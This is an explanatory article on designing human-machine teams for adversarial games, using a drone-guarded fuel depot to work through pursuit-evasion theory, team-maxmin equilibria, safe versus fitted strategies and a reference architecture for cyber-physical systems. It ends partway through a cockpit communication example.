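# Human-machine teams in adversarial games: goals, decision aids and trust

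## What a human-machine team in an adversarial game is

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that work toward a common result and depend on each other's actions. In an adversarial game, the team also faces an opponent, either a player or another team, that gains when the human-machine team loses and can adapt to it. Much of the work on such teams comes from defence research, and many of the experiments use computer games.

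An operator at a screen directs three drones to keep an intruder on foot out of a fenced fuel depot until guards arrive. The intruder watches the drones and changes route when a gap opens. This is a pursuit-evasion game, in which one or more pursuers try to catch, block or steer one or more evaders. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory in the 1950s for missiles chasing aircraft that dodge as well as they can. The US Navy later used it to work out how a surface ship should keep a submarine under surveillance, according to *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre. In the solution to that game, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, because the submarine would stay under surveillance longer if it strayed from its best manoeuvre and would escape sooner if the ship did.

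Suppose software on the operator's screen marks the stretch of fence where the intruder will probably try next and proposes a position for each drone. This software is a decision aid, a system that gives a person predictions, recommendations or a way to rehearse a choice, but leaves the choice to the person. If one of the drones instead detects the gap and flies off to close it, that drone is a machine teammate, a machine that chooses and carries out its own actions in the game alongside people. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) makes the same distinction between AI that offers non-binding suggestions and AI whose own actions directly influence the outcome. Against an opponent, the difference matters mostly because of time. The operator can still reject a bad suggestion, but if a drone wrongly leaves its post, the intruder may get through before anyone reviews the decision.

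### What an opponent adds to teamwork

The same operator and drones might spend the next day looking for a lost hiker. Bad weather and rough ground can make that search harder, but they don't adapt to the team's weaknesses as an intruder does. If the cameras lose people against the treeline at dusk, the intruder will approach along the treeline at dusk. A team's average performance over randomly drawn situations is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who chooses the situations.

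An opponent can also exploit a team's habits. People and machines coordinate better when each can anticipate the other. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* suggests that designers may want to restrict machines to a limited set of actions, partly to make the computation manageable and partly because predictable machines are easier to trust and certify. But the intruder can learn that set of actions too. If the nearest drone always answers an alarm, an accomplice can draw one away at will by rattling the north fence. How much predictability the operator needs, and how much the team can safely allow, will differ from game to game.

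Rattling the fence is also a deception, an action meant to change the team's beliefs. A belief here is what a person or machine holds to be true of the situation, with some level of confidence. A machine that tracks only the intruder's location will be deceived. The Australian article argues that machines also need estimates of other agents' estimates, such as where the intruder thinks the drones are and what the intruder thinks the operator expects. In principle, this nesting could continue without end. The article cites recent work suggesting that the higher levels may soon stop affecting which action is best, which would keep the calculation finite, but it says that the mathematics and algorithms still need development.

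The team can also act to affect what players know, which would be pointless if everyone knew everything. A drone may climb to a vantage point where it blocks nobody but shows the operator where the intruder went, or it may stay behind a building so that the intruder cannot count the defenders. Control engineers use the term "dual-control effect" for an action's ability to change both the situation and what somebody knows about it.

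Finally, the other side can see some of the signals teammates send each other. A drone that swings early and wide toward the south gate shows the operator where it is heading, which is useful when the radio link is poor. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions. An intruder watching the drone can infer its goal too, and encrypting messages doesn't hide its movement. In the hiker search there is little reason to make a drone less legible. At the depot, it might be better to show the planned route on the operator's screen and have the drone turn late.

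### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

A planner who treats another agent's deliberate moves as chance commits what Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Crusoe behaves as if he were alone on his island until he finds a footprint, and then he fortifies his house.

Tsebelis contrasts deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when police may be nearby. Both are choices between a risky act and a safe one under uncertainty, but only the police respond to how many people take the risk.

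Some illustrative numbers show what follows. A driver gains 1 by speeding unnoticed, loses 4 if the police are there, and gets 0 by keeping to the limit. If the police patrol with probability *q*, speeding is worth

(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 1 − 5*q*,

so it pays as long as *q* is below 1/5. Doubling the fine turns this into 1 − 9*q*. Anyone who treats *q* as a fixed fact, like the chance of rain, will conclude that the heavier fine must reduce speeding.

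The police have a choice as well, though. Say that a patrol gains them 3 when drivers speed and costs them 1 when drivers do not, compared with staying at the station. If drivers speed with probability *p*, patrolling is worth

3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the police always patrol, drivers stop speeding, so patrols become a waste, and once the police stop patrolling, drivers speed again. The only stable outcome (the equilibrium) is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. Drivers speed with probability *p* = 1/4, and the police patrol with probability *q* = 1/5. If the fine doubles, the police patrol less often (*q* falls to 1/9), but drivers speed just as often (*p* stays at 1/4), because the fine isn't part of the police's payoffs.

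This result applies at equilibrium, and only in a game where no pair of fixed choices is stable. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may well cut violations in the short run, before the police adjust. He also argues that the players need not be especially clever, because the same equilibrium can arise when both sides shift toward whatever has worked better for them.

A planner at the depot could make the same mistake. Suppose the log shows that intruders came from the north on seven nights out of ten. The intruders were responding to the old posting, so the pattern will change if two drones are posted in the north every night, as it would not if the log recorded weather. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* finds the same flaw in software built for a single agent, which treats whatever it did not cause as an effect of nature. A machine that attributes a change in the adversary's position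 to chance will not recognise a change of plan, let alone counter it. The article says that most existing AI systems have this limitation. Programs that play chess, Go or poker do account for an opponent, but the article criticises them for assuming pure competition, with little or no teamwork. The depot needs a machine that can account for an opponent and work with teammates at the same time.

### Tool or teammate

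Whether the three drones are part of the team or just its equipment depends on what they do. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on military uses, follows research on human groups in defining a team as interdependent members who each have a role and responsibilities and who pursue a common goal. A human-AI team has at least one person and at least one AI system that must coordinate to complete the task. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding of the task. Several scouts who each report to an officer and get separate orders are not a team in this sense either.

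To count a machine as a teammate, the committee requires interdependence and a degree of autonomy. Autonomy always means being free from someone's control to do a particular thing. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode has a lot of autonomy in that one respect, while a person who may act only on orders has very little. By this test, a drone is a teammate if it holds its own sector, passes the intruder on to the next drone and shifts over when a neighbour leaves a gap, whereas a drone that the operator steers with a joystick is a tool.

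A machine teammate can still be a bad one. The National Academies report describes a study in which a synthetic crew member helped people control a remotely piloted aircraft, a task without an adaptive opponent. It could exchange messages in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. Worse, the people adopted its way of working, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole team.

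Researchers use the word "team" much more loosely than the committee does. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected 53 papers, containing 54 experimental studies, that used the term "human-AI team" in their titles or keywords. They grouped the studies by how the members depended on each other, whether roles were interchangeable, who led and how information flowed, and found five main types.

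| Type of team | Studies | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI recommends, then one person decides | Labelling images |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members in different roles work at the same time and share the lead | Photographing targets from an aircraft |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI alternate in different roles, with one of them in charge | Preparing food orders in the video game *Overcooked* |
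| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI have the same role and share the lead | Scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share the lead | Agreeing on quiz answers |

With only the decision aid, the depot team is an AI assistant, the most common of the five types. Once the drones choose their own moves, the team fits none of the types, because everyone acts at the same time while a single operator stays in charge and relays information. The closest study in the sample, in which one person taught five drones how to move, also fell outside the main types. Findings about AI assistants may therefore not carry over to the drones. Hughes and Habli warn against such transfers in general, and they doubt that every study in the sample involves a human-machine team. If a team had to include an AI with unique capabilities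 that people perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded, including all those of AI assistants.

The typology has another gap when applied to adversarial games, because neither its categories nor its reporting checklist covers whether the team has an opponent. As a result, *Netrek*, a game in which a person and several AI players destroy enemy ships, falls into the same type as aerial photography. A designer who borrows from this literature also has to ask who gains if the team fails and whether they can adapt.

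Some researchers would drop the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", because he thinks a machine presented as a buddy will mislead and then disappoint its users. Shneiderman (2021) calls pictures of a human hand shaking a robot hand archaic clichés. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, he thinks the teammate metaphor leads to machines that imitate human sociability and to confusion over who is responsible, while the tool metaphor leads to predictable machines under human control. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object for a different reason. They argue that collaboration presupposes parties of similar status, and that a commercial product may be only a fake peer. The danger at the depot is that an operator who thinks of a drone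 as a colleague may expect it to notice, as a human colleague would, that the noise at the north fence sounds staged.

The committee replied that armed forces have long worked with animals, so a teammate need not be human. People accept a search dog as a teammate even though it does not search the way a person does. On this view, the word describes a function and does not imply equal authority or any loss of human control. The National Academies report also calls it misleading to give AI human-like features that encourage people to see it as human. The committee conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, and it defended the word partly as a standard to aim for.

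Others have looked for a third term. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes people as "handlers" of systems that are not people but have become too opaque and unpredictable to count as simple machines. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and suggest the term "sidekick".

The two main camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests, since both want a human in charge. They differ largely over whether the word gives users false expectations, a question the committee answers from its own judgement. The committee's functional test is still the more useful one for the depot, because a drone that moves by itself leaves gaps that the others must cover, whatever it is called. But passing the test does not guarantee good results. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a finding that human-AI combinations did worse, on average,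 than the better of the two parties alone.

### The order of the design steps

The designer starts by specifying who plays the game, what each side can see and do, and the game value, which in a zero-sum game is the result each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The designer then describes the team and divides the work, checks that people and machines rank the possible outcomes in the same way, and chooses a machine teammate that people can play with. The designer plans the decision aid after that, because what it should predict or propose depends on who makes which moves. The next step is to consider reliance, meaning what the operator does with the advice, and how well the operator's trust matches the machine's reliability. Finally, the designer tests the team against an opponent who is free to adapt, and may have to return to any of the earlier steps if the team fails.

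## Writing the game down and finding what the team can win

To write a game down, a designer must specify the players, the possible states of the game, each player's moves, what each player sees, when play ends and what each side gets. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) does this for a classic problem from Isaacs, in which two fast cutters chase a slower fugitive ship. The right-hand column below does the same for the depot.

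| Part | Two cutters and a fugitive ship | The fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two pursuers against one evader | The operator and three drones against one intruder |
| State | The map coordinates of the three vessels (six numbers) | Positions of the drones and the intruder, battery charge, minutes until the guards arrive |
| Moves | Each vessel picks a heading at every instant and keeps a constant speed | Drones pick headings, the operator reassigns drones, the intruder walks, waits or hides |
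| What each sees | Everyone's current position | The team sees what the cameras show, which is little along the treeline at dusk; the intruder sees any drone in plain view |
| End of play | A cutter reaches the same point as the ship | The intruder touches the fence, a drone gets within five metres of the intruder, or the guards arrive |
| Payoff | Time until capture, which the ship wants long and the cutters want short | 1 to the team if the fence stays untouched, 0 if not |

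Small changes to the last row give a different game. Theorists call a game with a yes-or-no payoff a game of kind, and one whose payoff is an amount, such as the time until capture, a game of degree. The depot is a game of kind as long as everyone knows when the guards will come. If their arrival time is uncertain, it becomes a game of degree, because every extra minute of delay is worth something to the team.

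The list of moves matters just as much. *Game-theoretic Utility Tree for Multi-Robot Cooperative Pursuit Strategy* (Yang, 2022) gives a group of robots only two decisions: whether to surround the evader in a circle or a semicircle, and then which of two chasing tactics to use. The evader also has two choices at each stage. This reduces a complicated chase to two small payoff tables that a robot can solve during the chase, but the solution covers only the moves in the tables. If the intruder at the depot lies down in the long grass and nobody listed that as a move, the solution doesn't include a response.

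### What a saddle point guarantees

Isaacs called games like the cutters' chase differential games, because differential equations describe how the state changes while both sides steer. Let *T*(*p*, *e*) be the capture time when the pursuer uses strategy *p* and the evader uses strategy *e*. A pair of strategies (*p*\*, *e*\*) is a saddle point if

*T*(*p*\*, *e*) ≤ *T*(*p*\*, *e*\*) ≤ *T*(*p*, *e*\*)

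for every other *p* and *e*. The number in the middle is the game value. By the left-hand inequality, a pursuer who plays *p*\* makes the capture by that time whatever the evader does. By the right-hand one, an evader who plays *e*\* stays free at least that long whatever the pursuer does. Neither side has to predict the other to get this guarantee.

A pursuer with speed 2 starts 6 units away from an evader with speed 1. If the pursuer always heads straight at the evader, the gap shrinks by at least 2 − 1 = 1 unit per unit of time, since the evader can do no better than run directly away. So the pursuer can guarantee capture by time 6. If the evader runs directly away in a straight line, the pursuer must cover 6 + *t* units to catch it at time *t*, which is impossible at speed 2 before *t* = 6. The evader can therefore avoid capture until time 6, and the value of the game is 6. If the starting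 distance is *r* and the pursuer's speed is β > 1, with the evader's speed still 1, the same argument gives a value of *r*/(β − 1).

In harder games somebody has to guess the value as a function of the state and then check the guess. The check is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. If *V* is the capture time still to come under best play, the equation for this kind of chase is

min over the pursuer's headings, max over the evader's headings, of (rate of change of *V*) + 1 = 0.

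When both sides play their best, *V* falls by one minute for each minute of play. In the simple chase, the guess that *V* equals the gap satisfies this condition, because the gap shrinks by exactly 1 per unit of time. If the evader moves more slowly than it could, *V* falls faster and capture comes earlier.

Some games, such as the one between drivers and police in Tsebelis's example, have no saddle point in fixed choices. But a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices always has one if both sides may choose at random.

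### A chase in the open

Now the evader is safe if it reaches the line *x* = −5. It starts at (0, 0) with speed 1, and the pursuer starts at (6, 0) with speed 2. Can the evader reach the line before the pursuer catches it?

Start with the points that both players, running straight, would reach at the same moment. Since the pursuer is twice as fast, these points are twice as far from the pursuer as from the evader:

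2√(*x*² + *y*²) = √((*x* − 6)² + *y*²).

Squaring both sides gives 4*x*² + 4*y*² = *x*² − 12*x* + 36 + *y*², which simplifies to *x*² + 4*x* + *y*² = 12. Adding 4 to both sides gives

(*x* + 2)² + *y*² = 16,

a circle with centre (−2, 0) and radius 4. The evader gets first to every point inside it. Geometers know it as an Apollonius circle, and Weintraub and colleagues give the general form: the centre lies *r*/(β² − 1) from the evader, on the side away from the pursuer, and the radius is β*r*/(β² − 1). With *r* = 6 and β = 2, these are 2 and 4.

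The disc stretches from *x* = −6 to *x* = 2, so it crosses the line *x* = −5. The evader needs 5 time units to reach (−5, 0), while the pursuer, 11 units away, needs 5.5. Every point on the evader's path is also inside the disc, so the evader reaches the line without being intercepted.

The evader can't get out of the disc anywhere else if the pursuer can see its heading and always aims for the point where that course meets the circle. The two would reach that point together if the evader kept its course. If the evader turns before then, the new positions define a new circle, which is a scaled-down copy of the old one and touches it at the point both were aiming for. The new circle lies inside the old one, so turning doesn't let the evader leave the original disc.

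Heading straight for the evader, which is called pure pursuit, doesn't protect the same ground. If the evader runs due north, a pursuer who aims ahead catches it at (0, √12), or about (0, 3.46). A pursuer who always steers at the evader's current position follows a curve and catches it only at (0, 4). If there were a gate at (0, 3.8), the evader would reach it before this pursuer caught up, even though pure pursuit guarantees capture by time 6. Which strategies are good depends on the payoff in the last row of the table.

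A second pursuer now joins at (−6, 0), also with speed 2. By symmetry, the points the evader can reach before this pursuer form a disc with centre (2, 0) and radius 4, which stretches from *x* = −2 to *x* = 6. The evader can beat both pursuers only to points in both discs. These points form a lens between *x* = −2 and *x* = 2, with its tips at (0, 3.46) and (0, −3.46), so the evader can no longer reach the line *x* = −5. The second pursuer alone keeps the evader from that line, while the first stops the evader from running east.

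Two pursuers also catch the evader sooner. Against one, the evader lasted 6 time units and ended at (−6, 0), the far edge of the disc. Against two, it does best by running to a tip of the lens, where both pursuers arrive with it after 3.46 time units. But an extra pursuer helps only if it is in the right place. If the second one started at (12, 0), behind the first, its disc would contain the first pursuer's disc and it would contribute nothing. Weintraub and colleagues give an example with five pursuers and three evaders in which the fastest pursuer, working alone, catches the first evader after 20.01 time units. Pairing it with any of three others doesn't change that time, and pairing it with the fourth shortens it by 0.01 time units.

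The two tips of the lens are equally good for the evader, so the pursuers have to guess. If they head north and the evader heads south, they recompute from the new positions and usually lose very little. If all three head north, they stay level, and the evader can still turn south. Isaacs called this the perpetual dilemma. The loss from a wrong guess is small only because the pursuers in the model correct it at once. If a human operator takes two seconds to notice the turn, the loss builds up for those two seconds.

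Using the circles also means assuming that everyone can turn on the spot, there are no obstacles, and both sides know all the positions. In Isaacs's "homicidal chauffeur" game, a fast car that can't turn sharply chases a slow pedestrian who can dodge in any direction, and the car doesn't always win. A designer working with fixed-wing drones would have to add each drone's heading to the state and solve a harder game.

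Even a simplified solution gives a standard for judging a human player. Weintraub and colleagues describe an early NASA report that compared a manually piloted vehicle with an optimally controlled one. According to the report, solutions to differential games gave pilots useful information (a decision aid, in the terms used here), but using them for automatic control (a machine teammate) was not yet accepted practice.

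### Two teammates and a coin

The pursuers in the chase could coordinate without talking because each could see everything and work out the other's best move. Teammates who have to hide their choices from an opponent may also hide them from each other.

Suppose two teammates each pick site A or site B while the opponent picks one site to guard. All three choose at the same time. The team scores 1 if both teammates pick the unguarded site and 0 otherwise.

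If the teammates always meet at A, the opponent will learn to guard A, so the teammates have to randomise. Suppose one picks A with probability *p* and the other independently picks A with probability *q*. If the opponent guards B, the team scores with probability *pq*. If the opponent guards A, it scores with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The product of these two probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Neither *p*(1 − *p*) nor *q*(1 − *q*) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/4. The teammates reach 1/4 if each tosses a separate fair coin to choose between A and B.

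If they share one coin toss that the opponent can't see, they can both go to A on heads and B on tails. They always meet, and the opponent guards the site they chose half the time, so they score 1/2. They can't guarantee more than that, because an opponent who also tosses a coin will catch them half the time wherever they go.

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for a team without a shared coin. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, each member randomises independently, and the members choose their probabilities together so that the team's worst-case score is as high as possible. In the site game, that means two separate coins and a score of 1/4. The definition assumes that all the teammates want exactly the same thing, which a mixed team of people and machines can't take for granted.

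A team that settles for whichever equilibrium it finds can do much worse than one that plays the team-maxmin equilibrium. Suppose both teammates always go to A and the opponent always guards A. The team scores 0, but this is still an equilibrium, because a teammate who switches to B alone still scores 0 and the opponent has no reason to move. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, use a game of this form to show that a poor equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the team-maxmin one, since the ratio of the team's scores is 1/4 to 0. No equilibrium is better for the team than the team-maxmin one, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains, but the members still have to agree on it in advance.

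The team-maxmin equilibrium lacks the full guarantee of a saddle point. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, proves this for a version of the game with three pennies. Two teammates who randomise separately can guarantee only 1/4. If the opponent has to fix the odds first, the teammates can get at least 1/2 by looking at the odds and both going to the less guarded site. The result therefore depends on who commits first. If the teammates share a coin, they can act as one player, and the game becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with a value of 1/2.

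Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's value with a shared signal divided by its value without one. In the site game it is 2. The ratio grows quickly with the size of the team. For example, if three teammates choose among three sites and score only when they all match the opponent's choice, the team's value is 1/3 with a shared signal and 1/27 without one. They prove that with *n* players, counting the opponent, and *m* moves each, the ratio never exceeds *m*^(*n*−2).

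On average the loss was far smaller. In games with randomly generated payoffs, the ratio stayed close to 1, and in three-player games with many moves it settled at about 1.15. That should reassure a designer only if their game resembles a random one. Random payoffs rarely produce a game in which teammates must meet or strike together and lose everything if their moves don't match. Among the more structured games in the same tests, the exception was a class based on price competition between firms, where correlation seemed to matter more as the number of moves grew.

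#### Agreeing beforehand and talking during play

Teammates can use a shared coin to agree on what to do, but not to pass on what they find out afterwards. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extends the theory to games with several moves, where this limit matters. It compares a team that never communicates, one that agrees on a plan before play, and one that can also talk privately during play. Each added chance to communicate may help the team and never hurts it.

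Their clearest example adds a "spy", a team member who sees what the opponent did but has no useful move of their own. If the site game includes a spy and the opponent chooses first, the team still gets 1/4 with no communication. With a plan agreed beforehand it still gets 1/2, because the spy can't tell anyone what has happened. With a private radio, the spy reports which site is guarded, both teammates go to the other one, and the team scores every time. At the depot, the drone that climbs to a vantage point and blocks nobody is a spy, and it is useless if its link to the others fails. In a game with a single simultaneous move, a spy has nothing to report, and *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) notes that the different kinds of correlation are equivalent in such games.

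More communication also makes the best strategy easier to compute. Celli and Gatti show that when the team can talk throughout the game, an algorithm can find this strategy in polynomial time (the time needed grows manageably with the size of the game). Finding it is much harder when the team can only plan together before the game or can't communicate at all. Like Basilico and colleagues, they found that poor communication caused only a tiny average loss in random games, although the worst-case loss grows without limit as games get larger.

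Often a team can do no more than agree on a plan beforehand. Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, give the examples of the two defenders in a hand of bridge and allies in a battle who have no time or means to talk. Such a team can still pass some information through moves that everyone sees, if its members have agreed on what the moves mean.

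Farina describes the shared coin as a set of envelopes, each with a complete plan for every member, from which the team picks one at random just before play. The members don't need to be in contact at that point, because they can read the same clock and feed the time into the same random number generator. A human-machine team can build this easily by having the drones run the generator and the operator's screen show which plan is in force. But it has to stay secret, because an intruder who knows the generator and the clock can work out where the team will meet, and the team's score then drops from 1/2 to 0.

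### Safe play and fitted play

The analysis so far assumed the most dangerous opponent possible. A team that expects a particular mistake can try to exploit it. Weintraub and colleagues point out that if the control laws of all the players but one are known, the game becomes an ordinary optimisation problem for the remaining player. For example, a pursuer who knows for certain that the evader always flees north can wait there.

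Some evidence suggests that the best tactic against a real opponent can differ from the best worst-case tactic. In Yang's experiments, the evader changed direction or speed at random, and a single pursuer did much better with pure pursuit than by keeping the evader at a constant bearing, as the pursuer who aimed ahead in the worked example does. Aiming ahead probably helps less when the evader may soon turn at random. Yang ran only ten trials per setting, and an evader that moves at random isn't trying to win, so the result is weak evidence about one that adapts.

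A player with only a rough idea of its opponent can also solve a game against an estimate of that opponent. Leal, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Game Framework for Target Tracking*, simulated a ship tracker and an evader that each got only noisy readings of the other's direction. At every step, each could build an imperfect model of the other and solve a small zero-sum game against it. At every speed ratio tested, the tracker won more often this way than by only reducing its uncertainty about the evader's position. The evader mostly did best by fleeing in a straight line, although game-theoretic play helped it more when it was much slower. No people took part, and the win rates depend on the paper's own definitions of winning.

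A simple guarding game shows the risk of a fitted strategy. The depot has one drone left for two gates, and the drone stops any intruder who comes to the gate it guards. The team loses 2 if an intruder breaks in at the north gate, beside the tanks, and 1 if the break-in is at the south gate. If the drone guards the north gate with probability *g*, the team loses 2(1 − *g*) on average when an intruder tries the north gate and *g* when an intruder tries the south gate. These losses are equal at *g* = 2/3. The team then loses 2/3 a night on average, whichever gate the intruder tries, and no other value of *g* guarantees a smaller average loss.

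Suppose the log shows that the intruder has tried the south gate on eight nights out of ten. If the pattern holds, the average loss is 0.2 × 2(1 − *g*) + 0.8*g* = 0.4 + 0.4*g*, which is lowest when the drone never guards the north gate.

| How often the drone guards the north gate | Average loss if the pattern holds | Average loss if the intruder picks the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of nights (safe) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
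| 1/2 of nights | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Never (fully fitted) | 0.40 | 2.00 |

The safe strategy gains nothing from the intruder's habit because it makes both gates equally attractive to the intruder. In the open chase, by contrast, safe play did gain when the evader dawdled. Compared with the safe strategy, the fully fitted strategy reduces the loss by 0.27 a night if the log is right, but increases it by 1.33 if the intruder has seen through the strategy. The fitted strategy is the better choice only if the operator is more than 5/6 sure that the pattern will hold.

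The log may not be reliable enough for that, because the intruder may have created the pattern in it on purpose. While the drone plays safe, an intruder who tries the south gate every night does exactly as well on average as one who varies. The intruder therefore loses nothing by building up a false habit, and gains on the night the drone moves south for good. Better prediction software doesn't remove this danger if the intruder can learn how the software predicts. Opponents have beaten even very strong game programs by finding such weaknesses.

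Level-k reasoning is a common way to describe how players try to outguess each other. Behavioural economists use it to model people who are new to a game. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the other side. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on, so each player assumes the other reasons one step less.

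At the depot, a level-0 intruder might go for the tanks through the north gate without thinking about the drone. A level-1 operator therefore guards the north gate, a level-2 intruder goes south, a level-3 operator guards the south gate, and a level-4 intruder goes north again, with the choices alternating this way at every higher level. A level-3 operator stops every level-2 intruder but loses 2 by underestimating a level-4 intruder, and loses the same amount by overestimating a level-0 intruder.

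An operator who doesn't know the intruder's level can still play the safe odds, which lose an average of 2/3 a night against every level. As a compromise, the operator can limit the worst-case average loss and fit the strategy to the log only as far as that limit allows. If the depot can bear an average loss of at most 1 a night, the drone should guard the north gate on at least half the nights, even if the log is strong evidence for guarding it less.

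## Describing the team and dividing the work

Most of the calculations so far treated the depot's operator and drones as a single player. In practice, each of the four sees and can do different things, and they may disagree about where the intruder is. To divide the work among them, a designer first needs a description of the team that includes these differences.

*A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for describing human cyber-physical systems, in which people, software and physical machines jointly sense, decide and act. Its examples are self-driving cars, operating theatres, cockpits and emergency services. It focuses mainly on misunderstandings between cooperating people and machines, but the template can also include an opponent.

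### The ego system and its layers

Damm and colleagues call whatever the designer is currently describing the "ego system". It can be a driver, a car, a surgeon or a whole hospital. Its environment consists of everything that could keep it from reaching its goals, and the other systems in that environment have the same structure. At the depot, the designer would fill in the template separately for the operator, each drone and the intruder, and could then fill one in for the whole team.

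Each ego system has goals, ranked by priority where a ranking exists, and capabilities for reaching them, such as perceiving, communicating, delegating and moving. It also has a role, which affects its goals and capabilities. For example, a surgeon who hands an operation over to a colleague also transfers authority, and the colleague gains access to the patient's data. When the colleague finishes and drives home, that access ends and traffic law applies.

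The health state covers faults, illness and breaches such as a cyber-attack. An ego system doesn't control its own health and can be wrong about it, so Damm and colleagues count its health state as part of the environment. For example, a drone has to detect a cracked lens in much the same way as it detects rain.

The architecture has eight layers, of which the text defines seven.

| Layer | What happens there | Example at the depot |
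|---|---|---|
| Moral system | Norms and values limit the choice of goals | Never fly at a person's head |
| Reflection | Checks whether beliefs are plausible and actions acceptable | Could one person have run that far? |
| High-level planning | Sets goals and checks whether resources suffice | Protect the fence until the guards arrive |
| Strategy formation | Decides how to respond to each change in beliefs | Shift a drone if the intruder moves south |
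| Manoeuvre selection | Picks the next action and its timing | Leave for the south gate now |
| Reflexes | Handles low-level control and whatever people do without thinking | Swerve around a branch |
| Integrity and health-state management | Watches for faults and break-ins | Notice a forged message |

Lower layers can override higher ones. Damm and colleagues mention a driver who breaks traffic rules by swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid a deer. Similarly, a drone's collision avoidance might override an order to hold its position. An intruder who knew this could throw sticks at the drone to make it move and open a gap.

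### How close a belief must be to the facts

Every layer holds beliefs about the environment, each with a confidence level. The architecture's main requirement is that a belief about anything relevant come within a set margin of the facts after a bounded delay. The margin and the delay depend on the goal.

Suppose the intruder runs at 3 metres per second and a drone's camera locates people to within 2 metres. If a report is τ seconds old, the intruder may be as far as 2 + 3τ metres from the reported position. A drone stops the intruder by getting within 5 metres, so a report used for the final approach can be at most 1 second old. An error of 50 metres may do no harm when the team is deciding which of two distant gates to cover, and in that case a report can be up to 16 seconds old. A radio link can therefore be fast enough for choosing a gate but too slow for steering a drone.

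Damm and colleagues list many ways in which beliefs go wrong:

- Sensors and people see only part of the scene.
- Perception distorts what they do see. Radar shows ghost objects when waves bounce off tunnel walls, and tired people overlook things or filter out what doesn't seem to matter for their task.
- The model used to interpret the data may be inadequate. An aircraft system with no category for volcanic ash may classify an ash cloud as hail, which makes a detour seem optional.
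- Equipment fails, sometimes without the system noticing that its own sensors are at fault.
- Messages arrive late and get mixed with current observations.
- Somebody feeds false information into a sensor or a communication channel on purpose.

An opponent can use every item on this list and the previous one. For example, the intruder can approach along the treeline at dusk or move just after a report goes out.

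Confidence levels give some protection if they have a sound basis. Damm and colleagues allow a system to raise its confidence when several statistically independent observations agree. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be north or south, and each of two drones reports the right side 80% of the time. One report of "north" justifies 80% confidence, and two independent ones justify 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. But if both drones are repeating the same message from a third source, the second report adds nothing, and an intruder who forges that message produces two false reports.

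The architecture also assumes that other systems won't deliberately obstruct the ego system, except to pursue their own goals, until the ego system has classified them as adversarial. It does so after detecting an anomaly or getting a warning from another system, and then expects the kind of aggressive behaviour seen in earlier attackers. That seems reasonable on a motorway, but at the depot the system may take an intruder walking a dog along the fence for a passer-by until very late, and the intruder may then do something no earlier attacker did. The designer could instead treat everyone near the fence after dark as an opponent and accept more false alarms.

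### What teammates tell each other

*A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) deals with communication and starts from the idea that teammates agree on the layers at which they will cooperate. Two cars that meet at an obstacle need to coordinate only their next manoeuvres. Cars that cross a junction under a traffic control system coordinate strategies, and trucks that form a convoy to save fuel share plans for the whole journey. Reflexes are too fast to coordinate, so each system reacts by itself.

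For each kind of message, the designer has to specify how much damage follows if it doesn't get through, how soon it goes out of date, and when the receiver must have taken it in. Displaying a message on the screen doesn't meet that deadline if the operator hasn't noticed it. The sender should also state how confident and how precise the reported belief is.

Their main case comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who recorded a crew of three in a Boeing 727 flight simulator. As the aircraft climbed through 19,000 feet towards 33,000, the captain, who was handling the radio, asked for permission to climb higher. The first officer expected a yes and was already reaching for the altitude alert knob, but the controller told the crew to contact another control centre on frequency 132.8. The first officer pulled his hand back and looked at the captain, waiting for him to repeat the frequency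 over the radio as procedure requires. The captain looked back, so the first officer said "Thirty two eight". The captain checked that he had heard correctly, and the second officer confirmed it. Half a minute later the captain also missed the end of the next instruction, "expedite your climb", and the first officer supplied that too.

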